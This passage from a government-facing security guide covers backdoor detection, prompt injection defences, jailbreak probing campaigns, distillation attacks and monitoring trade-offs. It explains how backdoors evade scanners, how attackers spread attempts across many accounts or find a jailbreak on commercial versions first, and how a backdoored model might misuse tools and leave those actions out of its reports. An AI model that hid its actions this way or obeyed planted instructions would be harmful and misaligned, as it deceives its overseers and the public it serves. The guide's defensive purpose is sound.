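A simpler approach is to try many possible triggers and see which ones change the model's behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested them with a list of around 24,000 words and word fragments. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real tester would not know whether the list contained it, and the same 24,000 items could form nearly 14 trillion three-word triggers. Three automated methods that searched for the trigger without such a list never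 found it.

Some methods find phrases related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. Such a result would still give a buyer good reason to investigate.

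Attackers who know about a detection method can adapt to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a way to find part of a backdoor's trigger by analysing a model's parameters without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of the 16 from an attacker who had trained the models to evade it. The attacker could evade it without making the backdoor less reliable.

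Many organisations cannot see how their suppliers trained a model, so IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, the longest research effort in this field, to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that statistical analysis of a model's parameters works much less well on large models. Reconstructing the trigger that activates a backdoor was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes far more computing.

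The programme also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal calculations. On average, the best probe for each backdoor ranked an input that triggered the backdoor above a harmless input about 93.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers trained the probes on examples containing the trigger, which a buyer would not have.

Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, so a positive result doesn't prove an attack. If a stranger could exploit a model's weakness, the buyer's safest course is usually to choose another model, even if the weakness is accidental.

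### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test misses a planted behaviour. If a test never raises a false alarm, this formula gives the chance that a model which passes is still compromised:

chance after = (chance before × miss rate) ÷ (chance before × miss rate + 1 − chance before)

Suppose an agency starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is compromised. The table shows how far a clean result should reassure it, if the test works as well on the agency's model as it did in the experiment:

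| Test | Planted behaviours found | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger: questioning without the politician's name | 0% | 10% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: chat alone | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Microsoft's scanner: fixed-output backdoors | 87.8% | 1.3% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*: attacker who adapts | 0% | 10% |

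The scanner's result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves in fairly small models. A foreign intelligence service would probably test its backdoor against published scanners first. The agency should therefore run the tests, reject models that fail, and plan as though a model that passes might still be compromised.

A test also covers only the version tested. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking a digital fingerprint of the model in use against that of the approved one, in case someone has swapped the model. They also suggest buying from several developers so that officials can use one model to check another. GenAI.mil already offers models from three companies. Comparing models helps most if an attacker has tampered with a single company's model, and less against slanted web pages, because all three companies may have trained on them.

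### Choose what the system may read

Limiting what a system reads protects it from planted pages, which can mislead even a clean model. The default setting matters because most people never change it. In December 2025 an unnamed defence official said Gemini on GenAI.mil appeared to draw on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Older military tools searched document collections that their users had chosen. The official called the new default "catastrophic for accuracy" and complained that nobody had trained staff to change it. Google pointed to a document about how it selects material but did not answer detailed questions. The Pentagon now offers training on each product, according to Lopez.

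An agency has three main options:

| Option | Coverage | Upkeep | Political risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list: the system reads only named sources | Narrow; weak on breaking news | Moderate: staff add sources and review old ones | Critics may say the agency favours friendly outlets |
| Exclusion list: the system reads everything except named sites | Almost the whole web | Constant: campaigns move to new addresses | Excluded publishers may allege censorship |
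| Open search with visible source labels | The whole web | Heavy: staff must find out who runs each site | The agency may appear to repeat propaganda, and publishers may dispute their labels |

An approved list suits a service with a narrow purpose. A benefits assistant can work entirely from the agency's own rules and forms, as GOV.UK Chat does with government web pages. The list should name specific sections of a site where possible. If it includes a newspaper's whole site, the system may also read the comments under the articles.

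Filtering suspicious comments afterwards is difficult. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports a test of programs that look for unnatural writing. The planted text was more fluent than genuine users' posts, so a filter that removed awkward writing would have kept it and deleted honest comments. Having a language model check each user-written passage would have increased the number of model calls by 7 to 11 per cent.

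GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list and has tested one containing 191 sites on Claude. The list cut the number of answers whose searches turned up those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But roughly a third of the answers agreed with the contested claim either way (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that blocking a site does not necessarily keep its claims out of answers. Other sites may repeat them, or the model may have learned them in training.

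A government that uses an exclusion list also has to choose who compiles it. American conservatives have accused GDI of using its ratings against right-leaning outlets, so adopting its list would draw the government into that dispute. A list limited to sites under legal sanctions would be easier to justify but would miss many campaigns.

Labels give officials the most information if they appear beside the claim. Chatbots often leave out the notices that appear on the sites of Israel's contractors, so the agency's software should add the labels itself, using a table that staff maintain. If nobody has researched a site, its label should read "owner unknown".

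### Limit what a hidden instruction can do

An approved list does not stop prompt injection, because people also give the system their own documents. Suppose a claimant uploads a landlord's letter to a benefits assistant, and the letter has an instruction in white text at the bottom to mark the claim as verified. The claimant may not know the instruction is there. The assistant may obey it, so the agency has to limit the damage this could do.

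The main principle is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The assistant has to read the letter and fill in the rent and the address. It doesn't require permission to verify claims, open other people's files or send messages. Without those permissions, the hidden text can at worst make it enter the wrong rent, which a caseworker can check against the letter.

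Least privilege also limits what a backdoor can do if testing has missed it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes models that secretly misuse a tool, such as a file search, when a trigger appears. The user sees the same answer whether or not this happens, so the agency should have its own software record every action the system takes and block any that are not on a permitted list. This software has to run outside the model, since a compromised model could omit actions from its reports.

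A person should approve any action that is hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment. The approval screen should show the exact action and the document it is based on, because the model's summary may be wrong. A caseworker who sees 300 requests a day will soon approve them without reading, so agencies should first remove permissions the system doesn't need and save approval for the few actions that matter.

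### A worked example: a briefing tool

Suppose a foreign ministry wants a tool that drafts two-page briefings on foreign disputes, using the web and the ministry's confidential papers. The ministry can run an open model on its own servers or have a vendor install a stronger commercial model in a secure government environment.

The ministry picks the commercial model to write the drafts and the open one to check them against their sources. It scans the open model itself, but the vendor won't hand over the commercial model's files, so the contract requires an outside assessor to scan the exact version the ministry will use.

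To look for bias, staff write 100 pairs of questions about similar acts by different countries, such as two naval blockades. They ask the questions in English and in the languages of the countries concerned, with web search off. Regional experts then judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.

To look for triggers, staff run each of 500 old briefing requests twice, once with the ministry's real letterhead, names and file formats and once with invented ones. If the drafts differ in substance more often than drafts from two runs of an identical request, staff investigate. This could expose a backdoor triggered by the ministry's name, but not one triggered by a secret code word.

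A government briefing tool needs different source rules for different parts of a briefing. For treaties, UN resolutions and official statistics, the tool uses only sources on an approved list. Such a list would miss too much news in the first hours of a crisis, so for news the tool searches the open web but skips sites under sanctions. It labels each claim with the name of the source's owner, and puts claims found only on sites with unknown owners in a separate box marked "unconfirmed". An official who wants to know what the Russian government is saying can switch on a mode that fetches Russian state media and labels it as such.

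The greatest danger is giving one model both web access and confidential papers. A hidden instruction on a web page could make it copy a line from a paper into the address of the next page it opens, and the owner of that page could read the line in the site's logs. The ministry therefore divides the work. One session reads the web and writes notes but cannot open the papers. Another combines the notes with the papers but cannot reach the internet. An instruction that survives in the notes could still distort the draft, but it could not make the model send anything out. The tool can save drafts in one folder and has no access to email.

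Before launch, staff make 40 test pages, each with a harmless hidden instruction, such as to end the briefing with the word "pelican", and run the tool on them. Even if the tool follows none of the 40 instructions, the true rate at which it follows such instructions could be as high as about 9 per cent, so the other limits stay in place.

An official must open the sources behind each briefing's main claims and sign the briefing before it goes to a minister. During the trial, the ministry tells reviewers that some drafts will contain deliberate errors, then plants a false claim in one in twenty drafts. If reviewers miss half of the false claims, the ministry needs to give them fewer drafts or more time before it relies on their signatures. The contract requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that staff can repeat the tests on the new version.

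## Detect and slow repeated probing of a deployed system

Outsiders can keep testing a system for as long as it runs, even though the agency's own tests end at launch. In a probing campaign, they coordinate their attempts and record what gets past the safeguards. No defender can stop every attempt, so the practical aim is to detect the campaign early and make each further attempt take more time and resources.

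### Why persistence pays

Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards of a tax office's chatbot succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1 per cent, someone who tries once will almost certainly fail. A group that tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a group that tries 5,000 times has a 99 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3 ÷ p attempts, or 3,000 here. Safeguards that cut p to a tenth raise this to 30,000 attempts, which software can still make unless something slows it down.

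The group can hide its work by spreading it over many accounts. If it divides 5,000 attempts among 100 accounts, each account makes 50 and has only about a 5 per cent chance of a success. An analyst who reviewed the accounts one at a time would find that about 95 had achieved nothing, and might conclude that the safeguards had worked. Defenders therefore have to pool evidence from many accounts.

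Real success rates can be much higher than 0.1 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. At that rate, about 3.4 per cent, 86 independent attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The rate is an average across many models and kinds of request, so it may not apply to any one product.

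#### Where independence fails

The formula overstates the attacker's chances when the attempts resemble one another. If a filter recognises a certain kind of message, 1,000 slightly different versions may all fail. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a test of this sort, in which the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. None produced a reusable jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacks were a random sample, 0 successes out of 1,500 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2 per cent. But they were a basic set, and a new kind of attack might do better.

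The formula understates the chances of an attacker who learns from failure. FAR.AI found 63 reusable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, and 385 with 500 attacks guided by experts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, simulated attackers who could see only whether a service allowed or blocked each request. An attacker with a fixed plan succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time, and one who learned from those results succeeded 99.4 per cent. Even a bare refusal gives an attacker information, and a refusal that explains which rule the user broke probably gives more.

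Defenders also change the odds during a campaign by suspending accounts or patching a weakness. The formula shows why volume matters, but it can't predict when a particular campaign will succeed.

### Why a recorded success keeps its value

Campaigns gain little from one lucky answer, so they look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. Finding one may take skill and thousands of attempts, but once somebody has written it down, other people can copy and use it.

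A group can also save a jailbreak until it is most useful. Suppose activists find a way to make a benefits chatbot insult pensioners. If they use it immediately, the developer may notice and fix the weakness within a month. If they wait until the week before an election, the screenshots will do more damage and the government will have less time to respond. An unrelated update may fix the weakness while they wait, so a careful group would store several jailbreaks.

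Attackers can search for a jailbreak outside the government's system. GenAI.mil, for example, offers versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and anyone can open an account on the ordinary versions. A group could make 5,000 attempts on a commercial product and try only the successful one on the government system. The agency's logs would then contain a single conversation, with no failed attempts before it. Because outsiders can't log in to a military platform, the group would also need an insider, or a document containing the jailbreak that an official opens on the platform.

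No published test seems to measure how often jailbreaks transfer in this way. Government versions may have different instructions and filters, and safeguards can vary between customers of the same company. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told US investigators that it moderates accounts differently and treats paid American accounts as lower risk, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Some jailbreaks would therefore fail on the government version. An agency can find out which ones still work by trying jailbreaks that succeed on the commercial version against its own system.

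### How much effort a jailbreak takes

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, measures safeguards by how long the team needs to break them. The team needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

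Some of that improvement may have come from fixing a known vulnerability. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes reflects how well a stored jailbreak still works as much as how hard it is to find a new one.

The effort also varies by subject and company. Davies reports that one model took about five hours of effort for requests about biological weapons but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had concentrated its work on biology. This is a warning for public bodies, because the harms that worry a tax office, such as advice on hiding income, are probably not the ones AI companies spend the most on preventing.

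AISI bypassed the safeguards of every model it tried. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that its team used thousands of automated questions in one demonstration, and took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

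FAR.AI's results look more encouraging because its test was cheaper and more mechanical. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted the search, $14,200 of testing had found none. The better safeguards therefore stop people who reuse public techniques on a small budget, but there is little reason to think they would stop a government willing to pay experts for weeks of work.

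Some attacks take so many attempts that they are hard to hide. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that one jailbreak took about 660,000 automated queries to develop, and predicts that many real systems would have banned the attacker along the way. Developers can also repeatedly probe their own systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on one processor, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release.

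#### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes the results. Investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators bypassed the safeguards with common methods, which they did not publish, and got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

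The tests show that determined people can succeed within about a working day, but they don't establish a success rate. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistics and that nobody should use the results to rank the products. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added beyond an internet search.

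FedScoop reports that one of the companies reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the investigators that a third had received harmless answers, a third (about 100) refusals, and the rest safer alternatives. If the refusals came from one account, a simple count would probably have singled it out long before testing ended. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company did suspend an investigator's account, but only after testing had finished.

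### Evidence of campaigns on a large scale

The largest known campaigns of repeated questioning aimed to copy models rather than jailbreak them. They used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models, but most forbid competitors from doing so. An unauthorised distillation campaign needs much the same equipment as a search for jailbreaks: many accounts, automated questions and a store of the answers.

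Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

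Other companies have reported similar activity. Lawfare mentions an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, and OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* reports that Kratsios named no companies in the memo and promised to share information with American developers, work with them on defences and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He also accused the foreign entities of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, so efforts to copy a model can also involve breaking its safeguards.

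The next day, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the American claims "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026).

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. China's commerce ministry called these claims groundless too, and accused the United States of using distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

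#### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, uses the case to argue for export controls, and has not published its logs. But its account is specific. It traced accounts through network addresses and shared payment methods, and matched details attached to requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in spring 2026 that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

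The September advisory adds three agencies' support to the accusation, but at least one of its details is doubtful. It says the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025. The overall accusation does not depend on this date, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established.

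Defenders can learn from these cases without knowing who gave the orders. If Anthropic's count is right, one operator can control 20,000 accounts at once, so the tax office example's assumption of 100 accounts is modest.

#### No confirmed campaign against a government system

No campaign of repeated probing against a government AI system appears to have been publicly confirmed. The named targets of the distillation campaigns are commercial models, and GAO tested ordinary commercial accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department, but those attackers used AI against public bodies rather than repeatedly probing a public body's own AI until its safeguards failed.

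The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Agencies have little reason to publish such incidents, and an agency that reviews accounts one at a time could miss a campaign. A group that did its probing on a commercial product would leave almost no trace in the agency's logs.

### Defences that make each attempt cost more

#### Verified access

Limits on each account achieve little if anyone can open another account in a minute. Suppose the tax office suspends an account after five refusals. A group that wants to make 5,000 attempts, nearly all of which fail, then needs about 1,000 accounts. Software can create that many if opening an account takes only an email address. If each account requires a verified taxpayer's identity, the group has to steal or borrow about 1,000 identities.

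Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by tightening checks on the types of account that fraudsters had used most, including education and security research accounts. Developers can also limit sensitive abilities to users they have vetted. OpenAI, for example, reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology functions of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders.

Officials already sign in to internal systems, so verifying them adds little burden. But requiring a passport to ask a public chatbot when a tax return is due would drive away people who have no passport or don't want the state to know what they asked. It makes more sense to leave the chatbot open, give it access only to public pages, and require a login only for functions that show or change personal records.

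#### Shared limits

A shared limit applies to a group of accounts that appear to belong together, for example because they use the same payment card, device or network. Attackers with 100 accounts, each limited to 50 messages a day, can make 5,000 attempts in one day. If the accounts share one limit of 50 messages a day, those attempts take 100 days, during which the developer may patch the weakness or update the model.

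Network addresses are a poor basis for a strict limit, because a whole library or university may share one address. The limit will affect fewer honest users if it counts refusals rather than messages. Thirty students asking about student loans would rarely get a refusal, while a group looking for a jailbreak would get many. A delay that doubles after each refusal slows such a group without locking anyone out after one mistake.

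#### Linking accounts

A shared limit works only if the defender can tell which accounts belong together. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic noticed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The September advisory's warning signs include nonstop use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and sudden changes in identifying details, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

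Some of these signs will not work for a government service. A search for jailbreaks can run at a modest pace during office hours, and a free chatbot has no subscriptions or payment cards. Linking users by what they write is therefore more important there.

Sun and colleagues studied campaigns in which every request looks harmless and the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. If the attacker's accounts share nothing the service can observe, no analysis of the requests can show whether one person or several unrelated people sent them.

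They proved that the outcome then depends on whether honest users return with recognisable accounts. If they do, an unfamiliar account asking for the same things is suspicious. If honest users are also new and anonymous, as they are on many public chatbots, the defender can stop more attacks only by blocking more honest people. If the attacker can retry after a block, the defender loses the advantage even when honest users have recognisable accounts.

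Their experiments support the theory. They tried ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each to block no more than 1 per cent of honest requests for the same kind of help and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Each defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), had somewhat more promising results. A monitor that looks for harmful clusters across separate conversations helped, but attackers could still often get around it. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable identities, a barrier to creating new ones or control over how people use the answers.

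A campaign may also spread its accounts over several companies, each of which sees only part of it. The September advisory urges model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare their evidence. Just Security says one obstacle was that companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to tell competitors, so they shared little. It proposes official guidance like a 2014 statement in which US regulators said antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing cybersecurity information.

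#### Similarity search across logs

A group testing variations of one idea tends to send messages that resemble one another. To find them, software converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists. When the system refuses a message, the software searches recent logs across all accounts for close matches. If it finds 40 similar refused messages from 25 accounts in one week, an analyst should review them together.

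*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a related method on programs that classify images. A detector that compared new queries with earlier ones recognised an attack after an average of 20 queries on one dataset and 45 on another. If a defender could detect an attack on a chatbot after 45 attempts, an attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding before detection. Chatbots are harder to protect this way, however, because people can express the same request in very different words.

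Harmless messages can also resemble one another. The same study found that most of an older detector's false alarms came from similar but harmless camera pictures. On the day the government moves a tax deadline, thousands of people will ask the tax office's chatbot almost the same question. Analysts should therefore start the search from refused messages and treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of probing.

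#### Decoys

A decoy makes an attacker waste time or reveal themselves. The September advisory recommends that providers quietly send suspected distillers to a less capable model or subtly alter the answers they receive. This can spoil the attacker's records. A group that has stored 50 apparent successes, 45 of them worthless, has to recheck them all. But the US agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect in order to detect such countermeasures.

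A government service should not give altered answers to people it only suspects of probing, since many of them will be innocent. A claimant who receives a deliberately vague answer about housing benefit may miss a deadline and never learn why.

A safer kind of decoy is one that honest users never see. The tax office could put an invented form number, such as TX-9917, in the chatbot's private instructions and nowhere else. Nobody filling in a tax return has a reason to type it. If three accounts ask about form TX-9917, someone has probably extracted the instructions and shared them, and the accounts may be connected. The decoy detects only campaigns that get hold of the instructions, but it takes almost no effort to set up and should raise few false alarms.

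#### Regular retesting of old jailbreaks

Defenders should keep a record of jailbreaks that have worked, as attackers do. An agency can collect them from its own incidents, its suppliers and published research, and retest all of them whenever the supplier updates the model or the agency changes the model's instructions. An update that improves one behaviour can reintroduce a vulnerability that an earlier patch had fixed.

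After the GAO tests, OpenAI similarly sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives, IBTimes UK reports. Companies can retest only what they know about. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic asking GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. An investigator who keeps a successful method secret from the public should still give it to the developer.

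One failed retest is not enough to retire a jailbreak from the library, because a model's answers vary. If an old jailbreak still works one time in twenty, a single retest will miss it 95 per cent of the time. The agency would need to try it 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. The library would be valuable to an attacker, so the agency should restrict access to it and record who opens it.

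### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when hostile conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a month, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that flags 99 per cent of the hostile conversations and 0.1 per cent of the honest ones would flag about 99 hostile conversations and 1,000 honest ones each month.

- Hostile conversations flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
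- Honest conversations flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 99 of about 1,099 alerts, or one in eleven, are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all takes about 92 hours a month, including 83 hours spent on honest people.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Honest conversations flagged | False alarms a month | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
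| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 50,000 | About 1 in 500 |

A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher in real use than in the laboratory. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, examined detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal calculations. They set the detectors to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts from a curated dataset, then ran them on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of these, depending on the model. Real people write fragments, make odd jokes and paste in long documents, and a curated dataset may contain little of this.

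Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarms closer to the intended rate. It also showed that some detectors with good overall scores missed most attacks of certain kinds. An agency should therefore set the threshold on its own traffic and ask the supplier for a separate detection rate for each kind of attack. The agency will need plenty of data, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 honest conversations produce only about ten false alarms.

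#### What pooling alerts can achieve

Acting on groups of conversations instead of single ones can remove most false alarms. Suppose the 100 hostile conversations come from five linked groups of 20, and the honest ones also fall into groups of 20. The agency investigates a group only if it has at least three alerts. If false alarms are independent, an honest group has about a one in 900,000 chance of reaching three. With 50,000 honest groups a month, the agency would wrongly investigate about one every 18 months. It would almost certainly catch all five hostile groups.

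Real results would be worse, because false alarms are not independent. An accountant who writes training courses on tax fraud may set off the detector every day. If the attackers use 100 accounts that nobody can link, no hostile group reaches three alerts. Pooling helps most where people sign in with a verified identity.

The response should match the strength of the evidence. After one alert, the system can slow the conversation, which does little harm if the alert is wrong. Suspending an account should require several alerts and a person's decision, and the user should be able to appeal.

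### Monitoring and citizens' privacy

Every method of pooling evidence requires the agency to keep records of what people asked and, often, who they were. People tell a benefits chatbot about debts, illnesses and violent partners. When one alert in eleven is correct, an official reads the conversations of ten innocent people for each hostile one. Some people will stop asking if they learn this, and the first to stop may be those with the most to hide from an abusive relative or a vindictive employer.

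Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids US national security bodies from using AI for unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for protecting citizens' privacy. But it does not specify how long to keep logs, and it does not cover an ordinary benefits office.

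To reduce the intrusion, an agency can delete conversations after, say, 30 days if they raised no alert, and keep only the numerical lists that the similarity search uses. These lists are less revealing than the text but are not anonymous, since they still represent what someone asked. The agency can also hide names from reviewers until a second person agrees that a case is serious. A rule should bar the agency from using the logs to decide claims or look for unrelated offences. Otherwise, a claimant could be investigated for asking what happens to people who misreport their income.

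Deleting logs quickly makes slow campaigns harder to find. A group that sends three messages a month from each of its accounts may never leave enough in a 30-day log to reveal a pattern. Keeping all logs for years would catch more of these groups, but it would also create a store of sensitive personal messages that a hacker or a future government could misuse.

The best guide to how closely to monitor a system is how much damage a jailbreak could do. If a chatbot can only read public pages, a jailbreak may embarrass the government, but it can't reveal private records or stop a payment. Counting refusals and keeping logs briefly should be enough. A system that can change payments justifies closer monitoring, and its users have to identify themselves anyway. Removing permissions that a system doesn't need therefore also protects privacy, because the system then needs less monitoring.

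### Isolated systems and what the provider can no longer see

Governments often run sensitive systems in an isolated environment so that the company that made the model can't read what officials ask. Isolation also keeps outsiders from querying the system, but it cuts the system off from the people who know most about current attacks. A large developer sees attempted attacks on its commercial products every day and can recognise a jailbreak it saw last week, but it can't spot one in logs it never receives.

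US policy now limits the company's control as well. NSPM-11, signed in June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a national security AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to stop a supplier from cutting off soldiers in the middle of an operation, but it also affects routine defences. The developer of a commercial product can suspend a suspicious account or install a new filter within hours, whereas on a national security system it must wait for approval to install a filter that materially changes the model's behaviour, and the agency decides whether to suspend a user.

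The delay can be dangerous when the developer has already patched the commercial version. Attackers may be able to compare that version before and after the update to identify the weakness that was fixed, which the isolated copy still has.

Agencies can keep a system isolated and still get some of the provider's knowledge. The contract can require the developer to send its library of known jailbreaks and detection rules into the isolated environment at regular intervals, so that agency staff can use them to search the logs. If staff find a new jailbreak, they can remove names and secret details, check the result and pass it to the developer. The two sides can also agree in advance on a short test for urgent patches, so that approval takes two days instead of two months.

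This requires people inside the government who can run the searches and judge the results. NSPM-11 orders agencies to recruit technical staff and form partnerships with AI companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and testing systems together. A military agency may be able to hire such a team, but a town council probably can't. For an ordinary public chatbot, letting the provider monitor for attacks would usually be safer, under a contract that limits what the provider may keep and who may read it.

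## Respond to a confirmed campaign and assign responsibility

How quickly a defender can respond depends on where the campaign got in. An agency can block a web page in minutes, and a developer can often patch a jailbreak in days, but repairing a model that has learned from planted text may take months.

### Block the source and correct past answers

Suppose a ministry confirms that its briefing tool has been repeating a false story from one website. Staff block the site, then ask the tool the same questions again to check whether the story still appears. In GDI's test of an exclusion list, contested claims still appeared.

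The block does not correct answers that officials have already used. To find those, staff need a record of the pages the tool opened. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has a new contract clause that should help, in effect since 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system must provide a summary of its recorded retrieval steps in an audit trail. Staff could search the trail for the blocked address, find the briefings that used it and send a correction to everyone who received them.

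An agency that deletes conversations after 30 days would lose this record too. It could keep the list of page addresses longer, without users' names, because the addresses usually reveal much less than the conversations.

### Repair a contaminated model

If the claim came from training, blocking a site won't remove it. The developer has four main options, and the times below are rough:

| Repair | Time | Works best for | Main weakness |
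|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the model's output | Days | A known false claim or trigger | Misses other wordings |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours | Text that only the newer version learned from | Both versions may share a base model |
| Train the model further | Weeks | A slant that testers can measure | May leave an unknown backdoor in place |
| Retrain from scratch | Months | Planted text that the developer can find and remove | Very expensive |

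Reverting to an earlier version of a model helps only if that version's training data predates the campaign. Common Crawl held only a few dozen pages from Pravda's English site in late 2024, so a model trained on crawls up to then would have learned almost nothing from the site. But developers often release several versions of one base model, so going back one release may undo only some post-training.

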